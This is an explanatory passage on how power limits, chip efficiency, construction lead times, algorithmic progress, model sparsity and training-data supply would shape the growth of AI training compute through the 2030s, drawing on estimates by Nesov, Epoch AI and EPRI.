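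Cheaper or more plentiful chips would add little compute at a site that has already reached its power limit. The most important objection for such a site is that efficiency gains might slow sharply if chip sales stopped growing, because faster chips depend on chipmakers' research spending. Nesov answers that chip development takes many years, so the current boom could still be producing better chips in the 2030s. Neither side offers data on how efficiency responds to research spending. If the objection is right, the 1.05x row becomes much more relevant after 2030.

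Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) lowers his earlier compute estimates and makes the slowdown more gradual. It estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest pretraining run of 2026, 2 × 10^28 for 2028 and 2.2 × 10^29 for 2031, so growth slows from 3.9x a year before 2028 to 2.2x a year afterwards. The 2026 figure is a guess at the undisclosed compute for Anthropic's Mythos 5. The 2031 run would need 19 GW if efficiency grew 1.34x a year, or 9 GW if it grew 1.52x, under the assumptions used for the table of caps. Nesov thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could each have 10 GW of computing equipment by the end of 2027, but that equipment would also have to serve users and run experiments.

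Construction times could slow growth even if money is available. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that larger projects take longer to build. Meta's Hyperion site, planned for more than 1.5 GW, had an expected lead time of four to five years, and a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two. If a tenfold increase in power takes four years instead of two, power grows 1.8x a year instead of 3.2x. The first gigawatt sites do not clearly show this effect, since some took little more than a year to build.

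### What better algorithms would add

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with less compute, so they still help when power is fixed. EPRI cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell about threefold each year over the past decade. Sevilla and colleagues used an earlier estimate of a 44-fold gain in seven years, or 1.72x a year.

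Multiplying these rates by the growth in raw compute gives the growth in effective compute, which is the compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with the old algorithms. If power stays constant and energy efficiency grows 1.34x a year, effective compute grows between 2.3x and 4.0x a year. If raw compute grows 4.2x a year, effective compute grows between 7x and 13x. A power cap would therefore slow progress considerably but not stop it.

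Disagreement over the rate of algorithmic progress matters more than disagreement over chip efficiency. Over ten years, algorithmic progress of 1.72x a year compounds to about 220-fold, while 3x a year compounds to 59,000-fold, more than 250 times as much. Over the same period, the gains from the lowest and highest efficiency rates in the table of caps differ by a factor of only 40.

Algorithmic progress might not continue at 3x a year through a long freeze in power, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. One of Nesov's commenters guesses, with low confidence, that if all growth in compute and hiring stopped, algorithmic progress would halve in two to three years. If it fell from 3x to 1.73x a year (the square root of 3) after two and a half years, the ten-year gain would be about 1,000-fold. A power cap is less severe than the commenter's case, since research clusters would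 still get more efficient chips. The same commenter thinks that if growth in compute slows greatly by 2029, AI progress might not be clearly slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers take time to learn to use the hardware they already have.

Better model design can reduce the compute needed for training, but the saving may be hard to repeat. According to EPRI, DeepSeek-V3 matched Meta's Llama 3 405B on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute, on a cluster drawing about 3 MW. DeepSeek-V3 is a sparse model, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. Nesov, citing published experiments, estimates that using one parameter in eight cuts the compute needed threefold, and using one in thirty cuts it sixfold. DeepSeek-V3 uses about one in 18, so sparsity alone could account for a three- to sixfold saving out of its tenfold advantage. A developer that already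 trains sparse models can't get that saving again by adopting sparsity.

Sparse models also need more data. Nesov estimates that a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP at a sparsity of one in 32 would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens. By the same ratio, even the 1 GW run of 2035 at 1.34x growth would need about 1,200 trillion. Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion before 2023. Repeating data about five times works almost as well as using new data, but only part of the archive is high-quality text.

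Nesov expects 15 times as much raw pretraining compute in 2028 as in 2026. Greater sparsity could make this equivalent to 30 times as much, but a shortage of data could reduce that to about 20. He expects no further gain from sparsity between 2028 and 2031 and a worse data shortage, although he cautions that a sudden algorithmic advance could come at any time.
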